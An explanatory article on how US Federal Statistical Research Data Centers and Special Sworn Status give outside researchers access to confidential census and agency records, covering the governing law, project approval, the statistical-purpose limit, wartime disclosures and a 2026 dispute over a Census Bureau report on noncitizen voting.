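# Federal Statistical Research Data Centers and Special Sworn Status: how the US lets outside researchers use confidential records

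## What the research data centers are and how the network grew

Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure laboratories where outside researchers, mostly economists and other social scientists, analyze confidential records that US government agencies hold on people and businesses. The Census Bureau runs the centers jointly with host institutions, mainly universities and Federal Reserve banks. To use the records, a researcher must get approval for a specific project and then swear an oath of confidentiality. The oath confers Special Sworn Status, which makes the researcher subject to the same criminal penalties as Bureau staff. The arrangement is also relevant to the newer problem of giving vetted AI safety researchers access to models that companies keep private.

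A study of factories shows what confidential records add to published statistics. In the mid-2000s the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow wanted to know how much output China and India lose because capital and workers are in the wrong plants. They could not work this out from published statistics, which give an industry's total output, machinery and employment, because two industries with the same totals can divide their machines and workers very differently between their best and worst plants. Hsieh and Klenow built a model that estimates the loss from plant-level figures, and they needed a benchmark country. For the United States they asked for the Census Bureau's records on individual factories, covering nine rounds of the Census of Manufactures from 1963 to 2002 and the annual surveys from 1973 to 2001.

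Hsieh did most of the data work at the center in Berkeley, and the paper came out in 2009. It found that manufacturing productivity would rise by up to 50% in China and up to 60% in India if those countries spread capital and labor across factories as the United States does. Nagaraj and Tranchero retrace the project's history in *How Does Data Access Shape Science* (2023). Hsieh told them that he could not have written the same paper without the center's data. This is his own account, but the method supports it because the calculation starts from each plant's figures.

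### Microdata and public-use files

Microdata are records on individual people, households or businesses, as opposed to totals and averages. The Census Bureau publishes some of them. Its best-known microdata file is the public-use microdata sample of the American Community Survey, a large household survey that the Bureau runs every year. The sample contains individual answers for about 1% of the US population, and the Bureau releases it only after applying protections meant to keep anyone from identifying a person or a home (Census Bureau, 2025). Anyone may download it, and it is enough for many questions.

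Before the Bureau can release a file to the public, it must remove names, addresses and exact birth dates, replace specific places with large areas, and cap very high incomes. A researcher therefore cannot use the file to study one neighborhood, follow a person from one survey to another, or link that person to tax or health records. Businesses are even harder to disguise. An industry may have only a handful of large plants, so a record showing thousands of workers at a car factory in a particular state identifies the owner even without a name. The Bureau therefore publishes very little business microdata.

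Statisticians have three broad ways to protect confidentiality in the data they publish. They can coarsen the data, by rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. They can suppress figures, or withhold them. Or they can infuse noise, by changing values at random, swapping records between places or substituting artificial ones. Coarsening and suppression remove detail, while noise preserves it but makes some of it false. Random error in an explanatory variable also tends to shrink its estimated effect.

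Since June 2026 the Bureau has been barred from adding noise to the statistics in its own publications. The order came from its parent department, the Department of Commerce. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) made coarsening the preferred method and allowed suppression as a last resort, with the stated aim of accuracy. The harm falls mainly on small places and small groups, as the Census Bureau acknowledges in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports a public session in August at which the chair, Michael Hawes, was blunter: "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Data users had already objected. The Association of Public Data Users predicted less privacy, less usable public data, or both in its brief *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical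 Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

The same brief warned of an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, but the Bureau has since scheduled the main one-year tables for October 29, 2026. On October 13, however, the Census State Data Centers (2026) noted that the microdata sample still had no release date. The previous year's sample came out only in December, so the lack of a date in mid-October is weak evidence of lasting harm. The loss of detail is a better-founded concern, though it will happen gradually because the Bureau plans to finish converting the survey in 2029. Outside researchers who publish from a research data center may still use other methods of protection, provided they state that their views are their own. If public files do become less detailed, the gap between what researchers can learn from them and what they can learn inside a center will grow.

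### From one office to 37 centers

The Census Bureau set up its Center for Economic Studies in 1982 to assemble the microdata it had gathered, at first on manufacturing, and to give researchers restricted access to them. This access also served the Bureau's own interests because, according to its 2008 program rules, every file is the product of dozens of decisions about definitions, coding and editing, and faults in those decisions are found only when someone uses the records in serious analysis. But researchers had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters, outside Washington, to use the records.

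The first center elsewhere opened in Boston in 1994. The city was chosen partly by chance, because the Bureau's regional office there was willing to provide the room. The center later moved to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization in nearby Cambridge. Other centers opened at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1996 and at Berkeley in 1999.

Money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, turned these few sites into a network. Universities competed for grants to start a center, and the NSF and the Census Bureau judged the applications together. Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine users and administrators about how this worked. Demand mattered, but the NSF also wanted researchers in every part of the country to have similar access, so a nearby center counted against an applicant.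 Stanford, about 40 miles from Berkeley, didn't get its own branch until 2010. Klenow, who was at Stanford, said he would probably never have begun the factory study without a co-author at Berkeley.

Committed advocates also helped universities get centers. One interviewee said that forty people who vaguely liked the idea would never produce a center, but one influential professor who kept pushing might. Even after winning a grant, a university could wait years for its center to open. Because openings did not simply follow rising research output, Nagaraj and Tranchero could compare economists who gained a center with similar economists who did not. They found that gaining a center increased economists' output in leading journals.

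Carnegie Mellon's center closed in 2004. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute in North Carolina, had a center from 2010 to 2018. Those were the only two closures up to 2019, when the network had 31 centers. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page gave the number as 37 on February 19, 2026. One of the newer centers is in Puerto Rico, and Jarmin's *A Milestone for Research in Puerto Rico* describes it as the first in a US territory.

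As the network spread to new locations, the data it offered changed too. Staff and visiting researchers improved old databases and built new ones, including a survey of how factories are managed. Other federal agencies saw that the system of secure rooms worked and began to offer their own confidential data through it. By 2016 the Census Research Data Centers had become the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, to reflect the wider range of agencies.

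### Who does what

The Census Bureau keeps the data on its own servers, which researchers reach from terminals inside the center. It also supplies and monitors the computers, vets the researchers, and checks results before they leave the center. The host institution provides the room and, usually through a consortium of neighboring universities and research bodies, shares the running costs.

Each data center has an administrator and an executive director. The administrator is a Census Bureau employee who works on site, helps researchers shape their proposals, trains them in the confidentiality rules and monitors their daily work. The executive director normally comes from the host institution, often as a professor or research economist, and oversees the consortium and the recruitment of new users. The director may support a project but cannot release any results from it.

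The partner agencies are the third party. They include the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the National Center for Health Statistics, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Each decides who may use its data, so a researcher who has taken the oath and has access to a center still needs the agency's approval. In June 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, citing limited resources, suspended access through the centers to all but one of its restricted datasets.

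### The data and the laws that cover them

The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data* page groups the Bureau's own data into a few categories, listed below with an example or description of each.

| Kind of data | What one record describes | Example or content |
|---|---|---|
| Business censuses and surveys | A company, or a single plant, shop or office | Census of Manufactures |
| Household censuses and surveys | A person or a household | American Community Survey |
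| Linked employer-employee data | A worker together with an employer | Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, which draws on state unemployment insurance records |
| Linked graduate-employer and researcher-employer data | A graduate or university researcher together with an employer | Records that follow people from campus into jobs |
| Administrative records | A person's or firm's dealings with a government program | Files from federal and state agencies |

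The links between files are often more useful than the individual files. The Longitudinal Business Database, among the most heavily used in economics, links workplace records from year to year. Researchers can therefore see workplaces open, grow and close, which a one-time survey cannot show. Linking records this way requires identifiers, which a public file cannot include.

The law that applies to a record depends on where the record came from. Title 13 of the US Code governs the Census Bureau and the information it collects under that title. Only sworn people may see this information, and the Bureau may use it only for statistical purposes, which means describing or analyzing groups and never making decisions about individual members. Title 13 also requires that an outside researcher's project benefit the Bureau's work.

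Title 26, the federal tax code, protects federal tax information, the data from tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) passes to the Bureau. The Bureau relies on tax records to keep its lists of businesses complete, so an economist studying how firms grow may need approval from both the IRS and the Bureau, even if the research is not about taxes. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) is the main protection for data that other agencies collect for statistics. A project that combines enough sources can fall under all three laws.

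### The path of a project

A researcher first talks with the administrator, who can tell them early on whether the data exist and whether the idea has a chance. The researcher then applies through the Standard Application Process, a common application for confidential data from federal statistical agencies, and explains the research question, the datasets, the need for non-public records and the benefit to the Census Bureau. The Bureau and any other agency whose data the project would use review the proposal. If they approve it, each person who will see the records undergoes a background check, takes the oath and receives Special Sworn Status. The researchers work in the center, or for some datasets over a secure remote connection, and can use only the files named in the proposal. Before a table or estimate can leave the center, the Bureau conducts a disclosure review to check that it reveals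 nothing about an identifiable person or business. The records stay on the Bureau's servers.

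## Special Sworn Status: who may take the oath and what it makes them

Without Special Sworn Status, the Census Bureau's secrecy law would keep outside researchers, such as university economists, from seeing the Bureau's confidential records. That law, section 9 of Title 13, forbids the Bureau to use people's answers for anything except statistics, or to publish anything that would identify a person or business. With a few exceptions, section 9(a)(3) also bars the Secretary of Commerce from letting anyone other than "the sworn officers and employees" of the department and its agencies examine individual reports.

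Section 23(c) of Title 13 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary to use "temporary staff" from federal, state or local agencies or from private organizations. These staff must take an oath to observe the limits in section 9. They must also help the Bureau do the work that Title 13 authorizes, which is why a research project has to benefit the Bureau.

Section 9 refers to "officers and employees" and section 23(c) to "staff", and neither states that sworn staff count as employees for the purpose of reading records. But the heading of section 23 is "Additional officers and employees", and an oath to observe section 9 would make little sense for people who could never see anything that section 9 protects. The Census Bureau takes the same view in the legal appendix to *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), which concludes that everyone doing research at the centers must assist the Bureau and take the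 oath.

That appendix labels the passage on temporary staff as subsection (b), although the heading above it correctly gives (c). In the Code, section 23(b) covers employing workers from other federal departments for fieldwork.

### What Congress changed in 1976

When Title 13 was enacted in 1954, it had no subsection 23(c). Section 23 let the Secretary create temporary positions and fill them under civil service rules, or employ people from other parts of the federal government for fieldwork with their superiors' consent. These arrangements suited a census, which needs many paid workers for a short time, but not a scholar who would keep a university job and take no money from the Bureau.

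Public Law 94-521, which mainly concerned a mid-decade census of population, added subsection (c) on October 17, 1976. The new subsection extended the pool of helpers to people from state and local government and private organizations, and required them to take an oath rather than go through a hiring procedure. The act also rewrote section 214, which makes wrongful disclosure a crime, to cover staff who have sworn to observe section 9 as well as employees who have taken the oath of office. Without that change, to convict an unpaid visitor, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that the visitor was an employee.

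Subsection (c) does not mention research or universities, and Congress soon wanted to know how the Bureau was using it. A January 1983 law, which the U.S. Code reprints in its notes to section 23, gave the Secretary 180 days to publish a policy statement explaining what temporary staff could do, how the Bureau appointed them, and what safeguards and penalties applied. Congress still let the Secretary choose the people and their functions.

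### Whom the Bureau may swear in

The Census Bureau's handbook lists three groups of people who can receive the status. The first have expertise that can contribute to the Bureau's work or are working on a joint project with it. The second work for an employer that performs a service for the Bureau under contract or supplies it with information for statistics. Federal law requires the third to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau.

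Researchers at the data centers qualify through their expertise, but many other people hold the status too. For example, the Census Bureau has used section 23(c) for a survey of young children's immunizations that it conducted for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. To find a child's vaccination record, the Bureau had to tell the child's doctor that the child was in the survey, a fact that is itself confidential. It therefore required the health care staff who handled these requests to sign a version of the form researchers sign.

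The Bureau also has more choice over researchers than over auditors. An auditor comes because a law requires the audit, but a researcher comes only if the Bureau judges that the project can help its data programs. According to the handbook, "No individual has a 'right' to appointment", even someone who believes that the Bureau needs his or her skills. Good credentials are therefore not enough, and a graduate student with a useful project may get the status when a distinguished economist without one does not.

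### From approval to the oath

The Census Bureau begins vetting researchers for Special Sworn Status only after their project is approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* gives an expected wait of 12 to 24 weeks for project approval. It can take longer when bodies outside the common application, such as state governments, must also agree.

The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require everyone who will use a center to live in the United States and to have lived there for at least 36 of the past 60 months. The rule is the same for citizens and noncitizens. A Brazilian doctoral student in her fourth year in Chicago can apply, but an American professor who has just returned from three years in London cannot. The likely reason is that investigators can check a person's history more easily in the United States than abroad.

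Applicants then undergo a background investigation. *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2023), which the Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis filed to justify collecting the paperwork, lists the forms. Applicants may have to complete the government's questionnaire for "public trust" positions, a declaration for federal employment, a release for credit checks, and Form I-9, which American employers use to confirm a new worker's right to work. Much of this paperwork is the same as for a federal job, although applicants will not be paid. Foreign nationals also give a history of where they have lived.

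The oath is on a separate form, BC-1759, the Census Bureau's *Special Sworn Status* (2012). A Bureau official must sign it before the security office starts work, and by signing accepts responsibility for the applicant's actions. The security office marks on the form whether it needs the applicant's fingerprints. The applicant signs a waiver of pay in front of a witness, then swears or affirms, before an authorized Bureau employee or a notary, not to disclose information from the Bureau's "schedules, lists, or statements" to anyone "either during or after appointment." Anyone who refuses gets no access to the Bureau's buildings or information.

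Regular staff make almost the same promise when the Census Bureau hires them. The Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* has "employment" where the researchers' version has "appointment".

The oath does not match the statute exactly. Section 23(c) requires temporary staff to swear to observe all the limits in section 9, including the rule that the data be used only for statistical purposes, but the sentence on the form covers only disclosure. A researcher who used the records to pick stocks, and told nobody, would break section 9 and the terms of the project without breaking the literal words of the oath. Read literally, the oath would also cover the totals that the Bureau publishes, whereas the crime in section 214 covers only information that section 9 protects.

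The last step is training, which researchers take every year and which covers data stewardship, Title 13, federal tax information and cybersecurity. Everyone takes the tax course, even people whose projects use no tax data, because they might see some by accident in the laboratory.

In the 2023 filing, the Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the Census Bureau's forms take a researcher 45 minutes and its training five hours. Together they expected 640 sets of paperwork a year, and put the government's annual cost of collecting and reviewing them at about $1.59 million, or roughly $2,500 a set. The estimates leave out waiting time, which is a larger burden on researchers than the forms and training.

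The two agencies revisited the requirements in 2026 and took comments until September 8, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026). The new estimate for the Census Bureau is 433 minutes a person, about an hour and a half more than before, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau and BEA Seek Public Input on Data Security Requirements* (2026), a training company's summary of the notice. Yet the estimated total for both agencies fell from 3,501 hours a year to 2,450, which at 433 minutes each would cover at most 340 people a year at the Census Bureau. The 2023 figures imply about 570. The agencies seem to expect fewer researchers, though these are planning estimates and the summary doesn't explain the drop.

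### One project at a time, and secrecy for life

The status covers one approved project and the datasets named in its proposal. An economist approved to study factory closures may not look up wages in a household survey or use the factory data to pursue a question outside the approved project. The Census Bureau tells researchers in the handbook that casual browsing of confidential data is illegal. A researcher who wants to do more must submit a new proposal or ask to expand the project, which the Bureau rarely allows and never more than twice.

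A researcher who starts a new project may still have active Special Sworn Status from an earlier one, but needs approval for the new data. Applicants state whether each team member already has active status, and an administrator can look this up. Someone with two projects at once has a separate workspace for each on the Bureau's servers.

The statute describes these researchers as "temporary" staff, although their projects typically last three to five years. Section 24(b) of Title 13 of the U.S. Code limits a temporary appointment to one year, or to the period for which Congress has funded a particular census if that is longer. It is debatable whether this limit applies to section 23(c), which refers to "staff" and not appointments, although the oath form calls the signer an "appointee". The Bureau's practice is consistent with either reading because it renews every researcher's status each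 October, at the start of the federal fiscal year. Researchers who have not completed that year's training cannot enter the laboratory.

Researchers must also report changes in their employer, home address, citizenship or visa. The 2023 list of paperwork includes a twice-yearly update on contact details and foreign travel.

When a project finishes, the researcher hands back the badge and loses access to the records, but must keep their contents confidential for life. Even revealing that a particular company appears in a dataset is a disclosure under the Bureau's rules, so a retired professor cannot name the factories she studied thirty years earlier. She can talk freely about the results that the Bureau cleared for publication.

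### In what sense a researcher is an employee

Some universities tell their researchers that the status makes them unpaid employees of the Census Bureau, which is a fair description of how the law treats them when they handle data. They may read records that section 9 reserves for sworn officers and employees, they make nearly the same promise as the staff, and they face the same criminal penalties for breaking it.

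The description is wrong in most other respects. On the Census Bureau's oath form, researchers offer to work without pay and waive any claim to it for themselves and their heirs. According to the form's notes, volunteers and contractors are not paid employees and do not receive the Bureau's payroll benefits. Researchers stay with their own employers, choose their own research questions and publish their views as their own.

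The difference could cost a researcher most in liability. The Atlanta Research Data Center's fact sheet for users says that the government covers its employees' negligence when they act within the scope of their jobs. Outside researchers who take the oath do not become federal employees or agents, according to the fact sheet, so they must answer for their own negligence or wrongdoing. On this account, a sworn researcher who carelessly ruined a university's equipment would be responsible for the damage, whereas the government would be responsible if a Bureau employee did so on duty.

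Atlanta's position is open to argument because it comes from a fact sheet, not a court ruling. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence, treats some unpaid people as employees if they are acting for an agency in an official capacity. A professor working on her own article would struggle to meet that test, though one repairing a survey with Bureau staff would have a better case. The safer course for a researcher is to assume that Atlanta is right and find out whether her university's insurance would cover her.

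A sworn researcher counts as Bureau staff only for seeing records and keeping them secret, and as an outsider for pay, benefits and, in Atlanta's view, liability.

### Agents, contractors, clearances and deemed employees

Several other arrangements also let people outside an agency see its protected information, and it is easy to confuse them with Special Sworn Status.

| Status | Where it comes from | What it allows |
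|---|---|---|
| Sworn researcher | Section 23(c) of Title 13 and an oath | Use of named Census Bureau records for an approved project |
| Agent under CIPSEA | A written agreement with a federal agency | Statistical work for that agency, under its supervision |
| Contractor's employee at the Census Bureau | A contract, and the same oath | Use of the records that the contracted job requires |
| Holder of a security clearance | An agency's decision under an executive order | Access to classified information that a job requires |
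| Deemed employee of Statistics Canada | Canada's Statistics Act, a contract and an oath | Use of confidential records while performing services for Statistics Canada |

CIPSEA's definition of "agent" expressly includes university researchers with Special Sworn Status from the Census Bureau, provided that they work under an agreement with the agency and under its supervision. According to the Atlanta fact sheet, such a researcher is not an agent of the United States, but that statement concerns who pays for an accident, not who may handle data.

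The Agriculture Department's statistics agency, NASS (2025), also uses the term "Special Sworn Status" for outside users of its data, but NASS's version does not give anyone access to census records.

Contractors are the group most similar to sworn researchers. A standard contract clause, *Title 13 and non-disclosure requirements* (2010), requires every contractor employee who will have access to Title 13 data to take the oath on the same BC-1759 form. The Bureau pays contractors for work it needs, while researchers bring their own questions, get no pay, and must show that answering them would also help the Bureau.

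A security clearance concerns classified information, whose release could damage national security. In their 2023 filing, the two agencies blur the distinction between a clearance and Special Sworn Status by describing the annual training as necessary to "obtain and maintain a security clearance". But the questionnaire they list is the one for public trust positions, and applicants for a clearance have traditionally filled in a longer one. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, whereas foreign nationals can take the Census Bureau's oath. Under both systems, a person must pass vetting and also need the particular information for an approved task.

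Canada's version has the clearest legal basis. Under the Statistics Act, only sworn people who are "employed or deemed to be employed" under the Act may examine a return that identifies someone. People under contract to perform special services are deemed to be employed, for the purposes of the Act, while they perform those services. A Canadian researcher can therefore learn from one statute that she counts as an employee and within what limits, while an American researcher has to work this out from two sections of Title 13, an oath form and a fact sheet about insurance.

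### Hard cases

Suppose a sworn researcher in Boston has a co-author in Paris who cannot meet the residence rule. The co-author may stay on the project, and the proposal must name him even though he will never enter a center. He can develop the theory, write code for the administrator to load onto the Census Bureau's servers, and help write the paper. He cannot see any result until the Bureau has cleared it, and the Bureau advises researchers to allow at least six weeks for a typical release.

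His colleague may not even tell him over the phone that an estimate came out positive, unless she has first had this cleared through a faster review for signs and statistical significance. Because a positive sign identifies nobody, telling him would probably break the Bureau's rules but not section 9, though she could still lose her access. An advisor who has not taken the oath would likewise have to guide a dissertation using only cleared results. The Census Bureau asks doctoral students to name their main advisor as a co-investigator and recommends that the advisor apply for the status too.

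Foreign nationals are eligible, but the Bureau asks anyone thinking of changing visa type to check with the administrator first whether they would remain eligible. The handbook does not list which visas would cause trouble. Visa type may matter because of Form I-9, which is used to check the right to work in the United States, and some visas restrict that right. A postdoctoral researcher who changes visas halfway through a project may therefore lose access even though she has already taken the oath. A researcher who moves abroad cannot use a center, because users must currently live in the United States, whatever their citizenship and however long they lived there before.

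The Census Bureau expressly bars sworn members of the same project from discussing respondents or uncleared results in a café or anywhere else outside a secure Bureau facility, even if they have seen the same records. Someone might overhear, and the Bureau also wants to avoid the appearance of a leak, because people who think their answers are getting out may stop giving them. Colleagues can still talk about published findings or the theory behind their model. To discuss respondents or uncleared results, they have to go back to the laboratory or use the chat program inside their project's workspace.

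## Statistical purpose: what the data may and may not be used for

Section 9 of Title 13 lets a sworn researcher use the records only for "statistical purposes", which Title 13 does not define. The usual definition comes from CIPSEA, and the Congressional Research Service applies the same wording to section 9. It covers the "description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", without identifying the people or organizations in them. CIPSEA also includes work on the methods and systems behind such analysis, so a programmer who removes duplicates from a census file has a statistical purpose even though she works with individual records.

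CIPSEA treats every other use of identifiable data as nonstatistical, including administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and judicial uses, and anything else that affects the "rights, privileges, or benefits" of a particular respondent. A study's topic does not determine whether its use of the data is permitted, and the same records can often serve both permitted and forbidden uses.

| Kind of use | Statistical | Not statistical |
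|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Estimate how many eligible families in a state do not claim Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | Tell the Medicaid office which families to enroll or remove |
| Regulatory | Estimate how a pollution rule changed output at the average factory | Check whether one factory obeyed the rule |
| Commercial | Measure how imports affect profits across an industry | Tell an investor one company's sales |
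| Law enforcement | Estimate what share of former prisoners find work within a year | Give the police a former prisoner's address |

Regulators and prosecutors may still use the totals that the Bureau publishes. Lawsuits under the Voting Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in elections, often depend on how many citizens of voting age live in a district. According to the Census Bureau's *Post-2020 Census CVAP Special Tabulation* page, the Bureau planned to produce these estimates for use in enforcing the act, and developed four ways to make them by combining administrative, survey and census records. The work involved linking individuals' records, but the lawyers would have received only totals.

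### Immunity from legal process

Section 9 also keeps census records out of court, but its explicit immunity from legal process covers only the copies of census reports that a person or business has kept. Other federal agencies may not demand those copies, and no court may admit them as evidence without the respondent's consent. Congress added this protection in 1962, after the Supreme Court's decision in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) let the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, obtain a paper company's own copies of census forms that the Commission could not get from the Bureau.

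The general prohibitions in section 9 protect the Bureau's own records, and *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) settled how far those prohibitions reach. After the 1980 census, Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, complained that the Bureau had listed occupied homes as vacant and so undercounted their residents. Both wanted to check the Bureau's address lists. Essex County requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. Denver sought them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. They argued that the law protects people's identities, so the Bureau could release addresses without names or personal details.

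The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Title 13 protects the raw data that people report, or that others report for them, whether or not the data identify anyone. Neither the Freedom of Information Act nor discovery could override that protection. The Court reasoned that a census needs the public's cooperation and that Congress had promised confidentiality to secure it.

In 1994 Congress allowed local officials to become "census liaisons" and check the address list, subject to section 9 and to the same criminal penalties as the Bureau's staff.

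### What a research proposal may not contain

In its February 2026 guidelines, the Census Bureau tells outside researchers to leave out any analysis that has a regulatory, commercial or other nonstatistical purpose, or that someone could perceive as having one. This restriction goes beyond CIPSEA's statutory definition. A study of shopping habits for a retailer might describe only groups and identify nobody, but its purpose would still be commercial. Even a professor with no client may have to rewrite a proposal that reads like evidence for a lawsuit.

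The Bureau also bans projects that bring in data on party registration, political contributions or anything else that would reveal an individual's party. A political scientist therefore cannot link voters' party registrations to their census answers, even to publish only averages. County election results would probably be acceptable because they don't reveal any individual's party.

The vaguest limit is that the Bureau "may not approve proposals that examine sensitive topics or populations." This could mean that the Bureau must refuse such proposals or only that it might refuse them. The second reading fits better with the advice that follows, which is to consult the administrator early. The guidelines do not define "sensitive", so someone who wants to study undocumented immigrants, for example, cannot tell from them whether the topic counts. Studying race does not by itself rule a project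 out, since one of the Bureau's examples of useful research examines how a neighborhood's racial makeup affects white and Black residents' plans to leave.

Proposals should not make specific policy recommendations, but researchers may study what a policy did. One example in the guidelines is assessing how effective welfare reform was. An economist may estimate that a training program raised participants' earnings by 4% on average, but her proposal should not argue that Congress ought to expand the program. She can presumably make that argument later under her own name, since she would then be citing published results.

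A researcher cannot use the confidential records to draw conclusions about a named firm. If two supermarket chains merge, she can estimate how mergers affect employment on average, but she cannot report what happened at those two chains. To discuss them by name, she must use public sources such as company accounts. This rule makes it hard to study a policy that affects only a few companies or one small place. Any estimate from the Bureau's linked employer-employee data must also draw on at least three states. An economist evaluating one state's minimum wage therefore needs workers from at least two other states in her sample, though she would usually want them anyway for comparison.

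### The wartime disclosures

The Bureau enforces these limits on researchers, but Congress sets the limits on the Bureau itself and can remove them. In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to other agencies for use in the war. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* reports that Congress suspended confidentiality with little debate, but it found no evidence that the Bureau released identifiable records as a result.

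That evidence emerged in 2007. Margo Anderson, a historian, and William Seltzer of Fordham University found documents showing that the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The Secret Service was investigating possible threats to the president, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. The Bureau met the August 1943 request in seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Seltzer took the speed as a sign that such requests were routine. Speed alone is weak evidence of that, but the two researchers also found references to five later disclosures. They concluded that the 1942 act had made the Bureau's actions legal, and asked it to withdraw its past denials, according to Fordham University.

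The Bureau's tables probably did more harm than the 79 names. Anderson told LAist that within days of Pearl Harbor, the census director began publicizing where "enemy aliens" lived, on his own initiative. The Bureau also supplied totals that helped the military remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and it apologized in 2000. The government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps.

None of those tables depended on the 1942 act, because they identified nobody. They would also meet today's definition of a statistical purpose, which protects individuals but offers little protection to groups. In 2004 it emerged that the Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security similar totals from the 2000 census, counting people of Arab ancestry by zip code.

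### The noncitizen voting report of 2026

The largest recent dispute concerns the Census Bureau's own officials. On August 18, 2026, the Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, a seven-page report with no named author. The analysts matched a commercial file of voters in the 2020 election to federal records on immigration, visas, passports and Social Security. They classed more than 128 million voters as citizens and about 24,000 as noncitizens, and left more than 32 million to be classified later. President Trump said the report proved that 24,000 noncitizens had voted illegally.

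The Bureau's matching system compares each record with a reference file, built largely from Social Security data, and replaces the person's name with an anonymous key. The analysts looked for keys that also appeared in a source on noncitizens, such as green card records. They removed anyone with evidence in any file of citizenship by election day, such as a naturalization oath, and counted the remaining voters as noncitizens.

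In the report, the Bureau defends its work on the grounds that the team saw no names or other identifying information and published only rounded totals, with no exact figure for any state with fewer than 15 cases. The Bureau cited its authority under section 101 of Title 13, a provision on crime statistics that the Bureau traces to a 1902 law.

The American Statistical Association (2026), the profession's main US body, called the work a use of the Bureau's resources "for non-statistical purposes far outside its mission" and told it to withdraw the report. Amy O'Hara, who once ran the Bureau's center for research on administrative records, wrote in *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting* that the Bureau had exposed its data "for political gain instead of statistical purpose." In a September 4 letter, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee (2026), who are in the minority,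 argued that section 101 covers information gathered in a census every ten years and does not let the Bureau merge government and private files. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the Bureau had never before studied whether individual voters were eligible.

The critics have a difficult case under CIPSEA's definition, because the report describes groups and identifies nobody. Analysis done badly or for a political reason can still meet that test. They have a better argument under section 9, which limits the use of information to the statistical purposes "for which it is supplied". Data-Clear supplied the voter file under a 2024 contract for improving surveys and the census, and its president told NPR that the contract documents did not mention a search for noncitizen voters (*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, 2026). However, section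 9 covers only information furnished under Title 13, and a court might decide that a purchased file was not furnished that way.

The criticism of the report's accuracy is even stronger. The 24,000 cases are about one in 5,300 of the voters analyzed, so a very small rate of false matches could account for all of them. Data-Clear's file had no Social Security numbers, so the Bureau matched voters on details such as name, birth date and address. It used only what it called high-confidence matches but published no error rate. Missing citizenship records could also inflate the count. People who become citizens as children through a parent, for example, need not take their own oath. A rough check is possible in Georgia, where the Bureau estimated that 400 noncitizens voted in 2020, but a state audit in 2024 found fewer than a dozen who had ever voted.

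An outside researcher would have struggled to get the same project approved, because commercial voter files usually include party registration in states that record it, and noncitizen voting is clearly a sensitive topic under the guidelines. A Bureau employee told NPR that career civil servants did not do the work and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The Bureau did not respond to NPR's questions.

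### Who can hold the government to the rule

Georgia's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, then asked the Bureau for all identifying information on the 400 cases so his office could investigate them. Handing it over would mean using a statistical project for law enforcement. If the linked file counts as Title 13 data, section 9 requires the Bureau to refuse, however good the state's reasons are.

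An error in a list of names used for enforcement can put a citizen under investigation, whereas an error in a published total distorts a statistic. According to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026), a whistleblower alleged that the immigration service had told staff to investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day, about 12 minutes each, and pressed them to enter law enforcement records against people. The Associated Press, in *More than 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (2026), checked a Justice Department list of suspected noncitizen voters in California and found no match on the state's rolls for more than 40% of the names.

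Courts can enforce limits on how agencies use records, but often only after the harm is done. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the federal personnel office had illegally shared millions of employee records with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit. The government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal information to modernize the office, FedScoop reported in *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The Privacy Act lets an agency share administrative records like these with its own employees who need them for their duties. Section 9 is stricter because it bars nonstatistical use of census answers, even when an official needs them.

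The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which advises on confidentiality, is the main check inside the Bureau. Political appointees had not traditionally held permanent seats on it. In July 2026 the Bureau changed the committee's charter to make a political appointee, Michael Lachanski, a co-chair, and dropped a requirement to reject political influence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Staffers Question Census Bureau Independence After Political Changes to Key Oversight Committee*. House Oversight Democrats say that Lachanski also leads a wider project on census data that has brought in at least six people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute. If so, he helps lead both the project and the committee that advises on such uses of data. The Commerce Department has also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to Wang's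 *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026).

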